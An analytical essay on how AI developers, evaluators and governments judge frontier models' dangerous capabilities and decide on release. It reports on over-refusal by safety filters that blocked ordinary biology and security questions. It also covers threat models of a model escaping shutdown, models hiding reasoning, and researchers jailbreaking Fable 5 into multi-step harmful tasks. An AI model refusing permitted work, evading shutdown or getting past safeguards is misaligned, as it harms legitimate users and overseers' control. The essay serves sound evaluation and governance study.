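An inability argument fails if people can get around the step that the model can't help with. Suppose a group has a 2 per cent chance of completing the step using the model and a 30 per cent chance of finding a specialist who will do it for them. If the two routes are independent, the group's chance of completing the step is 1 − 0.98 × 0.70, or about 31 per cent, so the model's weakness provides almost no protection.

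The substitute could also be another model with different strengths. Each model could fail a bottleneck assessment on its own, while someone using both might pass. A developer can respond by testing its model together with the best others on the market, and by choosing a step that people can't easily get past by spending money. This works well at the time of the test, but it makes the claim depend on what other companies release later.

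Some harms come from combining ordinary skills, with no special step to test for. If a developer tested the skills behind re-identification one at a time, none of the scores would look alarming. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their own template, since scores on separate sets of tasks may not reflect what a model can do when it combines the skills.

The solution is to test the whole task, which the Frontier Model Forum calls a threat simulation assessment. Its main advantage is that evaluators don't have to guess the bottleneck correctly. Consenting volunteers make such a test practical for re-identification. In biology, it requires a long laboratory trial with harmless materials, and even the largest trial so far was too small to rule out a doubling of novices' low success rate.

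Starting with the easiest scenario can also miss risks, because a model that is no use to a novice who lacks ten things might be very useful to a specialist who lacks only one. Developers therefore need a separate argument for each kind of actor, and Goemans and colleagues admit that it is hard to know when the list is complete. They also note that their template treats every claim as either true or false. If a safety case rests on ten independent claims, each with a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60 per cent.

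Inability arguments can still be useful, although these objections make them temporary and conditional. Whether one works depends mainly on how far the model's capabilities fall below the dangerous level and whether anyone can measure that gap, as two cases from 2025 illustrate.

### A successful exclusion

In November 2025 METR assessed whether OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, or any model OpenAI might develop in the following six months, could do either of two dangerous things. The first was to make AI researchers more than ten times as fast. The second was to acquire the resources to run independently of people and stop anyone from shutting it down.

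METR measured the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. On a set of mostly software tasks, the result was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR then projected OpenAI's past rate of progress on pessimistic assumptions, which gave a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It believed that most reasonable projections would stay below 20 hours, and that even 20 hours would not be enough for either danger. Agents at that level would still often fail at tasks that take a person a few days, and earlier agents had done worse in real settings than on tests.

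METR also looked for reasons it might have underestimated the model, but found none that changed the conclusion. Counting cheating as success raised the time horizon to 3 hours 50 minutes, and removing seven faulty tasks gave 3 hours 28 minutes. The model had up to 32 million tokens per attempt but gained little beyond 5 million. A hypothetical agent that matched the best result of any tested agent on every task would have scored about 10 hours, so the tests could still have registered a much stronger model.

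This exclusion is convincing because METR named the dangers, left a wide margin and set a time limit. It also disclosed what the conclusion depended on, including OpenAI's unverified assurance that the company hadn't suppressed the relevant capabilities or trained the model to hide its reasoning. A sudden breakthrough could also have broken the trend. The weakest part is probably the 20-hour threshold, which was METR's judgement of what the two dangers would require, not a measurement.

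METR called the risk very low, not zero, and left weapons and other misuse out of the assessment. The six months ended in spring 2026, and ruling out similar risks has become harder. In June, METR (2026) reported that its time-horizon result for a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, depended heavily on how it detected and treated some runs. A developer can't show a wide margin with a measurement that changes so much with the scoring.

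### A failed exclusion

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it could not rule out that the reasoning version, gpt-5-thinking, could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It classed the model as High in biology and chemistry, while stating that it did "not have definitive evidence" of this capability.

To argue that a model lacked a dangerous capability, evaluators would have had to find a necessary step at which it clearly failed. Knowledge and troubleshooting no longer qualified after o3's results against experts. Hands-on laboratory skill was the obvious candidate, but nobody had yet published a large trial. METR had several years of results on one scale, so it could estimate how far models were from being dangerous, but in biology no one knew how much more models had to improve before novices could succeed with their help.

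### Presuming the capability

OpenAI applied the safeguards anyway. Anthropic calls it a "zone of ambiguity" when tests can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold. The argument for presuming the capability in such cases is that wrongly ruling it out would do far more harm than wrongly presuming it.

Kaur shows how this affects the amount of evidence a developer needs. Suppose a developer considers releasing a dangerous model 100 times worse than needlessly delaying a safe one, and initially thinks its model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. If a dangerous model does harm once in 100 attempts, and a safe one half as often, the developer needs about 900 clean results to justify release. If the dangerous model does harm once in 1,000 attempts, the developer needs about 9,200, and if once in 10,000, about 92,000. Below some rate of harm, a large enough test of this kind is impractical,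 and Kaur recommends that developers rely on other evidence instead of asking for bigger tests.

Critics reply, with some justification, that such a presumption would restrict every capable model. When *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) compared models with thresholds for hazardous knowledge, most exceeded the one for biology and most exceeded the one for chemistry. A presumption based on knowledge alone would cover almost any good general-purpose model, including many that would be of little use to an attacker.

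Defenders of the presumption can answer that developers can still release the model with safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-5 to the public with extra safeguards in biology and chemistry, which most customers have no reason to ask about. Developers can also base the presumption on harder tests than those of factual knowledge. This is a reasonable answer for a company that controls access to its models, although the safeguards still hinder researchers in the restricted fields. For a developer of open weights, though, the presumption is close to a ban on release.

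The presumption also can't replace bounded tests, because somebody has to decide which models are close enough for it to apply. Developers of weaker models often decide this by comparing them with other models. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, for example, rates Beam's biological risk as limited because the model adds so little to what open-weight models already offer. Such a conclusion can exempt a model from the presumption without showing that the model is harmless.

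A presumption should also have a way to end, or a developer will never learn that its restrictions are unnecessary. The developer could commit in advance to relaxing them if, for example, the upper limit on uplift in a large human trial fell below a stated margin. Choosing the margin would require judgement, but the developer would have to defend it before seeing the result.

### Judging the risk that remains

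People who think capability is the wrong thing to judge start from the fact that the same ability can be much more dangerous in one release than in another. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose basing thresholds for misuse on expected harm:

expected harm = N × P × h

The expected annual harm from attacks is N × P × h, where N is the number of attempted attacks a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each successful attack. The AI-enabled harm is the difference between this figure with the model and without it. Anterola and colleagues then multiply that difference by a factor for the type of release, which is 1 for a model that anyone can use through a programming interface, less than 1 for vetted access, and possibly more than 1 for open weights.

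In an invented example, there are 100 attempts a year, each successful attack injures 1,000 people, and the model raises the chance of success from 1 to 2 per cent. Under general access, the additional harm is 100 × 0.01 × 1,000, or 1,000 injuries a year. If vetted access multiplied this harm by 0.05 and open weights multiplied it by 3, the same capability would cause 50 extra injuries a year under vetted access and 3,000 with open weights. The model might also encourage more people to try. With 150 attempts instead of 100, the extra harm under general access would double to 2,000 injuries a year, although the model's score on a capability test would be the same.

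OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks is based on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's is based on the additional harm it is expected to cause. Anterola and colleagues observe that a model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

METR's recent work partly reflects this view. METR still tests what models can do, but in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* it also proposes studying incidents inside AI companies and whether a company's own agents could do serious harm without getting caught. Both concern how models behave and how well people can control them, as well as what the models can do.

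The main weakness of judging by expected harm is that the numbers are missing where they matter most. Anterola and colleagues conclude that the evidence on biological weapons is too thin to support a numerical threshold. They have more data on cyberattacks, but still had to supply their own illustrative values for success rates and the effect of each type of release. A company that wanted to release a model could choose values that favor release, and outsiders would struggle to prove those values wrong.

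Judging the remaining risk also means trying to prove a negative. The claim that nobody can get past the safeguards is as open-ended as the claim that the model cannot help anyone make a weapon, and a single successful jailbreak refutes it. The rule of three applies to failed jailbreaks as it does to failed tasks. But the developer can watch for attempts, close accounts and repair a filter after release, so the safeguards only have to hold until someone notices the attack. This approach protects better against a weapons project that takes months than against re-identification, which can take minutes.

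Capability still determines how strong the safeguards have to be. With open weights, judging the remaining risk is almost the same as judging capability. The developer would need an inability argument that accounts for anyone who downloads the model having years to retrain it and add new tools, but METR was willing to look only six months ahead.

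## How developers decide on release

Tests often leave it unclear whether a model has a dangerous capability, so developers can seldom decide whether to release it from test results alone. They also need a rule for unclear cases. Recent releases illustrate four such rules, which companies often combine.

| Rule | Example | What happens if the tests are unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the model only if tests show the capability | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Release without extra restrictions |
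| Add safeguards unless tests rule the capability out | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Release with the safeguards |
| Judge the overall risk, counting the safeguards | Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Release if the remaining risk seems acceptable |
| Compare the model with what people can already get | Meta's Code World Model, assessed in a report of May 2026 | Release if the model adds little |

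The choice between waiting for proof and adding safeguards by default depends on how bad each error would be. Suppose that missing a dangerous capability is 100 times as bad as putting needless safeguards on a harmless model, and that the safeguards work. If p is the chance that the model has the capability, safeguards are worthwhile when

100 × p > 1 − p, which means p above about 1 per cent

A developer that waits until it is 95 per cent sure a model has a dangerous capability before adding safeguards is acting as if needless safeguards were 19 times as bad as a missed capability. That would be hard to defend if the capability could help someone build a weapon that could start a pandemic, but it might be reasonable if the capability causes only small and reversible harms.

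### Restricting a capability that tests have shown

In April 2026 Anthropic cited a leap in Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability and limited the model to selected organisations, which could use it to secure their software. In June Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, putting the model about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The evidence was less clear that the model had become much more useful in practice for finding flaws.

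The review supports the decision to restrict the model but suggests that the benefit was temporary. If other developers kept to the trend, they would have had comparable models about seven months later, so the restriction mainly gave defenders time to repair their software. Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public in June. It still considered such models a significant risk, but by then it had classifiers it trusted to block dangerous requests.

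Anthropic's April restriction, its most visible of the year, was discretionary, because no capability threshold in its policy required it. The May 2025 policy listed cyberattacks only as a subject for continuing assessment, and GovAI notes that the February 2026 version dropped the references to them. If Anthropic had decided not to restrict the model, outsiders would have had no written rule to cite.

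Waiting for proof of a dangerous capability before restricting a model is most practical in cybersecurity, where a model can prove it by breaking into a test system without harming anyone. In biology, the equivalent proof would be a working weapon, so a developer that waited for it would, in effect, restrict a model only after an attack.

### Adding safeguards unless the capability is excluded

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it placed the burden of proof on showing that the model was safe. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect that month, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). All the company's models were then at ASL-2, the ordinary level. ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights.

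To keep a new model at ASL-2 after a full assessment, Anthropic had to show that it had identified the most important threats, that tests gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and that an attacker with realistic resources could not elicit much more capability than the tests had. It also had to forecast how much the results would rise with further training and better elicitation before the next round of tests. If the company could not do all of this, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

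Opus 4 was the first model to receive the stronger safeguards. gentic.news reports that Anthropic activated them although it was uncertain whether the model had crossed the threshold. Opus 4 stayed below Anthropic's line in the planning trial, so a company that restricted models only on proof that they had crossed the threshold could have left it at ASL-2. Under Anthropic's rule, the amount of remaining doubt mattered more than whether the score was above or below the line.

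This rule is easiest to follow when the next level of safeguards is practical to implement, as ASL-3 was. But the policy also required Anthropic to confirm that an ASL-3 model was far enough below the following threshold, which concerned helping state weapons programmes. The company expected that threshold to require ASL-4, which it had not yet defined. If it had been unable to rule out that capability too, it would have been publicly committed to safeguards that did not exist.

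### Why Anthropic replaced fixed levels with risk reports

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic stopped specifying higher safety levels in advance, explaining that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. It gave biology as an example of a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that the company supported was also inconclusive, partly because stronger models were available by the time it ended.

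The ambiguity also weakened the policy's effect on other companies and governments. Anthropic had hoped that evidence of a model crossing a threshold would persuade them to act, but a company that isn't sure whether its own model is dangerous has a weak case for asking its rivals to slow down. Governments had moved slowly in any case. Anthropic also doubted that it could provide some of the higher safeguards alone, and cited RAND's judgement that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

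According to GovAI, the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because it would then have had to pay for very costly safeguards or pause. A strict rule gives little protection if the company that would bear the cost also decides whether the rule applies.

Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all of its public models and some internal ones, and describes their capabilities, the people who might misuse them, the safeguards and the remaining risk. Anthropic also has to explain whether the benefits justify that risk. It separately publishes a list of non-binding safety goals. According to *Section 2*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model was the first Anthropic assessed under the new policy, with less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out.

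### The criticism that Anthropic loosened a commitment

Anthropic described its old Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if necessary, and the new version removed it. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote about it in the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One commenter on that post recalled that Anthropic employees had repeatedly called the policy an explicit commitment and invited outsiders to hold the company to it.

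GovAI's reviewers also disliked the change at first, then came to see it more favourably. They note that the promise had always been conditional, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent safeguards was about to reach the same threshold. They think it is better for a company to be honest about what it will do than to leave in place a promise it would break. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitment without the new reports.

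Both sides have a point about the revision. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections at CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, but weakened its commitment at the next threshold, CB-2. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic anticipated ASL-4 protections at that threshold, including protection against theft by states. In the current policy, it promises to apply protections of ASL-3 strength to a wider range of uses and to send policymakers its recommendations about the most worrying threats. Protection against theft by states is now a recommendation for the whole industry.

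Anthropic's burden of proof also changed. In 2025 it had to show that an ASL-3 model was "sufficiently far away" from the next threshold. It now reports whether it believes the model has crossed that threshold. A model close to the threshold could fail the 2025 requirement and still be judged not to have crossed it in 2026.

### Judging the overall risk of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1

Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, was probably such a model. Anthropic concluded that it had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The 2025 and 2026 thresholds are worded differently, so the comparison is inexact, but Anthropic probably could not have argued that this model was far from the threshold.

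Anthropic reached a similar verdict on Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September. It treated the model as having crossed the CB-1 threshold, though it was not fully confident of this, and judged "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of CB-2. The verdict depended mainly on human experts, who rated the model's help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median score was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. No expert gave it a 4, the score for insights comparable to those of a world-leading specialist.

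There were only three chemistry experts, and they disagreed sharply. Two considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, a score of 3, and the third gave it 0. Their scores would average 2, but the average would have been 3 if the third expert had agreed with the others. The outside reviewers who questioned the model's token budget also noted that fewer than ten experts in total may have taken part, and that Anthropic had not disclosed any independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological capabilities.

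One exercise pointed towards the opposite verdict. Five biologists with doctorates were each teamed with an expert in language models and given 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the teams included specialists in plant disease. These teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell them from the others, and the best team without a specialist beat one of them on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that generalists using the model largely overcame their lack of expertise.

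That is close to what CB-2 describes, a team managing without a rare specialist. But there were only five teams, and Anthropic reports no comparison group that worked without the model. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without it, but they may have misjudged what they could have done alone. The exercise also concerned defence, and a plan that impresses graders may fail in practice. Anthropic gave more weight to the model's lack of original ideas and its poor strategic judgement, which was reasonable given what the threshold covers. Still, the results of the exercise help explain why Anthropic said it was uncertain.

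Anthropic then applied the wider biology safeguards anyway, as it had for Mythos 5. These safeguards are most of what its policy commits it to at CB-2, so the opposite verdict would have changed little for customers. Applying them reduces the harm if the verdict was wrong, but it also makes the threshold less important than it looks. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* makes this point, noting that developers now make many decisions in a grey area before a model has clearly crossed any threshold.

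### The verdict on Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released the next version on 9 November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the general public again received the model with strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations could apply for the less restricted version. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Anthropic again judged the model to be below CB-2, and quotes parts of the system card that describe the evidence.

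This time the exercise was larger, with 16 participants in each of two scenarios. Thirteen participants in one scenario and fourteen in the other believed they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the teams' work with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. However, no team's report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model still often misjudged which ideas were new and which details mattered.

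If the graders were right, teams did three weeks' work in about two days, but acceleration alone does not count towards CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but asks what result would have changed it. He also doubts that this method would catch a sudden improvement in advance. A score of 3 out of 10 for feasibility is reassuring, but it would be more reassuring if Anthropic had said beforehand that, for example, a 6 would cross the threshold.

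### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within months of its first policy. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework kept fixed levels. A model that reaches High must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it, and a model that reaches Critical must also have them during development. OpenAI applied this rule cautiously when it treated GPT-5 as High in biology without definitive evidence. As with CB-1 and CB-2, the harder decisions now concern the higher level, Critical, rather than High.

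Google DeepMind's 2025 framework defines critical capability levels and sets alert thresholds below them so that the company has time to prepare a response. Once a model reaches a critical level, the company may make it generally available only after an internal governance body accepts a safety case for it.

Both companies therefore also judge the remaining risk, but only after placing the model at a named level. This makes their decisions easier to compare over time than Anthropic's overall assessments. It also preserves the incentive GovAI describes, because a company can avoid the work a level requires by concluding that its model is just below it. An alert threshold reduces that incentive somewhat, since crossing it commits the company to prepare but not yet to impose a restriction.

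### Comparing a model with what people can already get

Meta classed the risk from Code World Model as "moderate" and released the weights on a marginal-risk argument, which was that the model added no serious risk to what was already available. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, dated 11 May 2026, compares it with three open-weight models from 2025. Given ten attempts at each of 40 hacking exercises, Code World Model solved 10, while the others each solved between 7 and 11. None of the four took full control of any of ten practice machines.

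This argument is attractive because Meta didn't have to determine how dangerous any of the models were. If none of the four could help an attacker, the release was safe, and if all of them could, an attacker already had the other three. The argument is stronger when the comparison models have open weights, as these did, because nobody can withdraw them. A model available only through a company's service is a weaker comparison, since the company can still add filters or close accounts.

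Small increases in the help models give attackers can accumulate. If ten developers in turn each release a model that helps attackers 5 per cent more than the previous one, each can call its own contribution minor, but the tenth model helps them 63 per cent more than the model that preceded the first.

Marginal-risk arguments also favour developers who are behind. Anthropic could not have used one for the biological capabilities of Fable 5, because its own assessments indicated that the model could give an attacker help that was unavailable elsewhere. A developer that reached the same level six months later could argue that Fable 5 already offered this help. That argument would be weak if Fable 5's filters were still working, because the relevant comparison is with the help attackers can get from the released product rather than with what the underlying model could do.

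Companies have gradually given themselves more room to loosen safeguards in response to what other developers do. According to GovAI, Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended this to cases where any competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar clause, which requires the company to announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

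Anthropic's current policy makes marginal risk part of the ordinary process, with conditions. If the company believes the industry as a whole is imposing high risk, and partly relies on its rivals' behaviour to justify going ahead, it has to explain how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals', describe the benefits of continuing, and say what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. thezvi welcomes the August 2026 report's inclusion of both absolute and marginal risk. Publishing both makes it harder for a company to present a dangerous model as safe merely because its rivals' models are dangerous too.

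### Releasing open weights

Anthropic made all its decisions about Claude models on the assumption that it could reverse them. Under the 2025 policy, if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, the company could block some responses or replace the model with a weaker one. No developer can do this once people have downloaded a model's weights. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that if it released weights, its tests of safeguards might be "difficult or impossible" to pass, because users could probably remove the safeguards easily by retraining the model.

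Meta did not test a version of Code World Model retrained to remove its safety training or improve its harmful abilities, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in language models. It acknowledged that such tests would be valuable and that other open-weight projects had explored them, and it planned to include them in the future.

The assumption that malicious novices are limited by not knowing how to retrain a model is especially weak for open weights, because one expert can retrain the model and put the result online for them to download.

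Meta's comparison might still hold despite this objection. If retraining improved all four models by about the same amount, Code World Model would still add little. But models with equal scores may respond differently to the same training. In some of the hacking exercises, models described the steps in general terms instead of carrying them out, which Meta thought might be an effect of safety training. Retraining could remove this behavior, so those failures are poor evidence that the models lacked the ability.

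The other test conditions also matter more for open weights. Meta gave the models only basic tools and 15 minutes per attempt. The time limit was probably adequate, since successful attempts usually finished well before it. But Meta accepts that better tools might reveal more ability, and once the weights are public, it cannot tighten a filter when such tools appear.

A developer can reduce uncertainty about a model's capabilities by offering it through its own service first and releasing the weights later. The delay gives outsiders time to find capabilities that the original tests missed, although it can't show what people will do once they can retrain the model. It also makes researchers who need the weights wait, so it makes most sense for models near the frontier, where no comparable open model exists.

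### The cost of caution

The launch of Fable 5 gives a rough measure of how much precautionary safeguards reduce a model's usefulness. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 before its launch, the weaker model took over on about 8 per cent of the tasks in the company's general index, mostly on science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, recorded refusals on nearly 100 per cent of biology and cybersecurity questions. The safeguards therefore had little effect on most users but a very large effect on those in the restricted fields.

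If people asked the same questions, August's retrained filter would divert about 150 biology queries for every 1,000 that the original diverted. By Anthropic's later standard, then, most of the original blocks were unnecessary. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that some harmless requests had stopped users' sessions mid-task and that the excessive blocking had become a running joke.

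These figures overstate the loss, because the weaker model could usually answer everyday questions about symptoms or coursework. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a better filter would have delayed the general release by weeks or months. Users whose requests had nothing to do with biology were better off getting the model in June with a crude filter than waiting until August for a precise one.

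Restrictions still hinder professional biologists most. Anthropic has opened a verification programme through which they can get less restricted access, but nobody has published a count of the projects that were delayed or moved to another model. Without one, a developer can calculate how often its filter makes mistakes but not how much those mistakes disrupt research.

Anthropic loosened the filter because the classifier had become better at distinguishing a patient's question from a weapon-maker's, not because it had found Fable 5 to be less dangerous. How much a cautious verdict hinders legitimate users therefore depends heavily on how precise the safeguards are, and a developer with better filters can reasonably presume a capability on weaker evidence.

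### How long a verdict lasts

A verdict on a model can become outdated even if the model doesn't change. Anthropic's 2025 policy therefore required a preliminary check of both new and existing models. A model needed a full assessment if it had improved by as much as it would with four times the training compute, or if six months of improvements in prompting, tools and fine-tuning had accumulated. The company used a time period for the second condition because it had no way to measure those improvements directly.

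Anthropic's current policy relies instead on risk reports every three to six months. It also requires Anthropic to publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Without this requirement, the reports could miss an entire version, since only ten weeks passed between the system card for Mythos 5.1 and the release of Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the situation on 15 July, and thezvi remarks that a month's delay would once have seemed fine but now seems like quite a while.

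A developer should reconsider its verdict before the next scheduled review if a new tool or training method substantially improves the model's results on the relevant tests. It should do the same if access to the model changes, such as when someone steals the weights or the developer expands vetted access, because a verdict for a few hundred approved laboratories doesn't cover the public. A change to the model or its safeguards also calls for a new test. Amazon, for example, repeated its radiological trial after retraining its model and updating the filter. If a developer changes only the filter, it needs to test the product again, but it can keep its verdict on the model's underlying ability.

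Developers should also reconsider a verdict if its reasoning turns out to be flawed, even without new evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about automated research, it concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. Without an adequate argument, readers have little reason to rely on the verdict, though METR's conclusion doesn't show that the risk was high.

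Failed safeguards are easy to overlook because they don't affect capability scores. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The gap began with the release of Opus 4, which depended on those classifiers. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's disclosure, Anthropic did not notice the gap for eleven months, and then retroactively revised its rating of the risk from known weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the April assessment of Mythos Preview, gives the earlier rating as very low but not negligible. By September the company called the risk "low, but still not negligible".

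Contractors are presumably easier to trace than anonymous customers, so the gap may have caused little danger. But more testing of the models would not have found it. A developer that relies on safeguards in its verdict therefore has to check that they are running on every route people use to reach the model, and reconsider the verdict when they are not.

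## Laws, regulators and outside testers

The companies that wanted to release Claude, GPT and Code World Model also judged whether those models were safe to release. Whether anyone else can overrule their judgment depends largely on who has the burden of proof. Inconclusive tests are a reason to hold a model back if the developer has to show that the risk is acceptable, but a reason to allow its release if the government has to show that the model is dangerous.

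The Active Site trial shows why it matters who bears the burden of proof. Its combined analysis of all five tasks gave a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 for the factor by which AI multiplied a novice's chances of success. That interval includes both no effect and a doubling, so a developer required to show that its models didn't double those chances would have failed, as would a government required to show that the models helped at all.

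### What the laws require before release

Of the laws discussed here, the European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to provide evidence that a risk is absent. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk large enough to affect the whole EU market. The developer can contest this only with "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model is an exception. If the presumption stands, the developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and reduce the risks it finds.

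The voluntary Code of Practice explains how to do this. Signatories decide in advance how much risk they would accept, release a model only if they judge its risk acceptable, and send the EU's AI Office a report on it. Developers therefore have to argue that the risk is acceptable, but they choose the criteria. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, finds that developers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks and what they tell the Office. The European Commission can test a model itself and ask the developer to restrict or withdraw it, but developers don't need its approval to release a model.

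California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their assessments when they release a model. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that breaks its own framework now breaks the law, which was not true when these policies were voluntary. But the company still writes the framework, and if its threshold is as vague as "significantly help", prosecutors would struggle to show that it had ignored a result.

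New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. It adds that the state can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but a company with weak tests could pass every year unless the audit also covers their quality.

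| Law | In effect | What it mainly demands | Must the developer prove that a capability is absent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Duties since August 2025 | An evaluation and, from signatories, a case that the risk is acceptable | Only something similar, to escape the presumption of systemic risk |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | A published method and a report on each new model | No |
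| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | A published method and incident reports | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | A published method and independent audits | No |

None of the three state laws would do much about re-identification. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes by an unsupervised model, or a model that evades control. If an agent exposed 10,000 anonymous writers one at a time, the harm would probably not meet this definition.

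### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government overruled a developer without relying on any law written for AI. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials on Thursday night about a report in which its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards, and at least five other companies also called. A source at Anthropic said officials telephoned at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", which they did not explain.

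In a letter that arrived that evening, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic it would need a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Journalists who saw the letter described its reasoning differently. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) says that Lutnick cited export-control laws but gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* says that he warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Both reports can be right if Lutnick named a danger but gave no facts to support it. That would also fit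 Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which complains that the letter lacked specific details and that the government had provided only verbal evidence.

Amazon's report was about Fable 5's safeguards, not the full ability of the underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the demonstration, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read the report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask.

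This comparison is good evidence that the reported bypass gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. But it covers only the tasks in the report, and a technique that works on an easy task may also work on a harder one. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), working separately, got harmful answers to single questions from Fable 5 within a few hours. After two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model to carry out harmful tasks with several steps. It was unclear whether this work influenced the order.

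Officials also objected to how Anthropic had responded. One source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had dismissed the problem as isolated when it should have fixed it or paused access. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. But a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it, which would mean officials reversed their judgement within days.

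In the *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked for the technical evaluations behind the order. They also asked whether other models had the same capability, whether the department had tested those models against the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the restrictions. A bounded claim would have answered most of these questions in advance. Without one, neither Anthropic nor its competitors could tell which test results would lead to another order.

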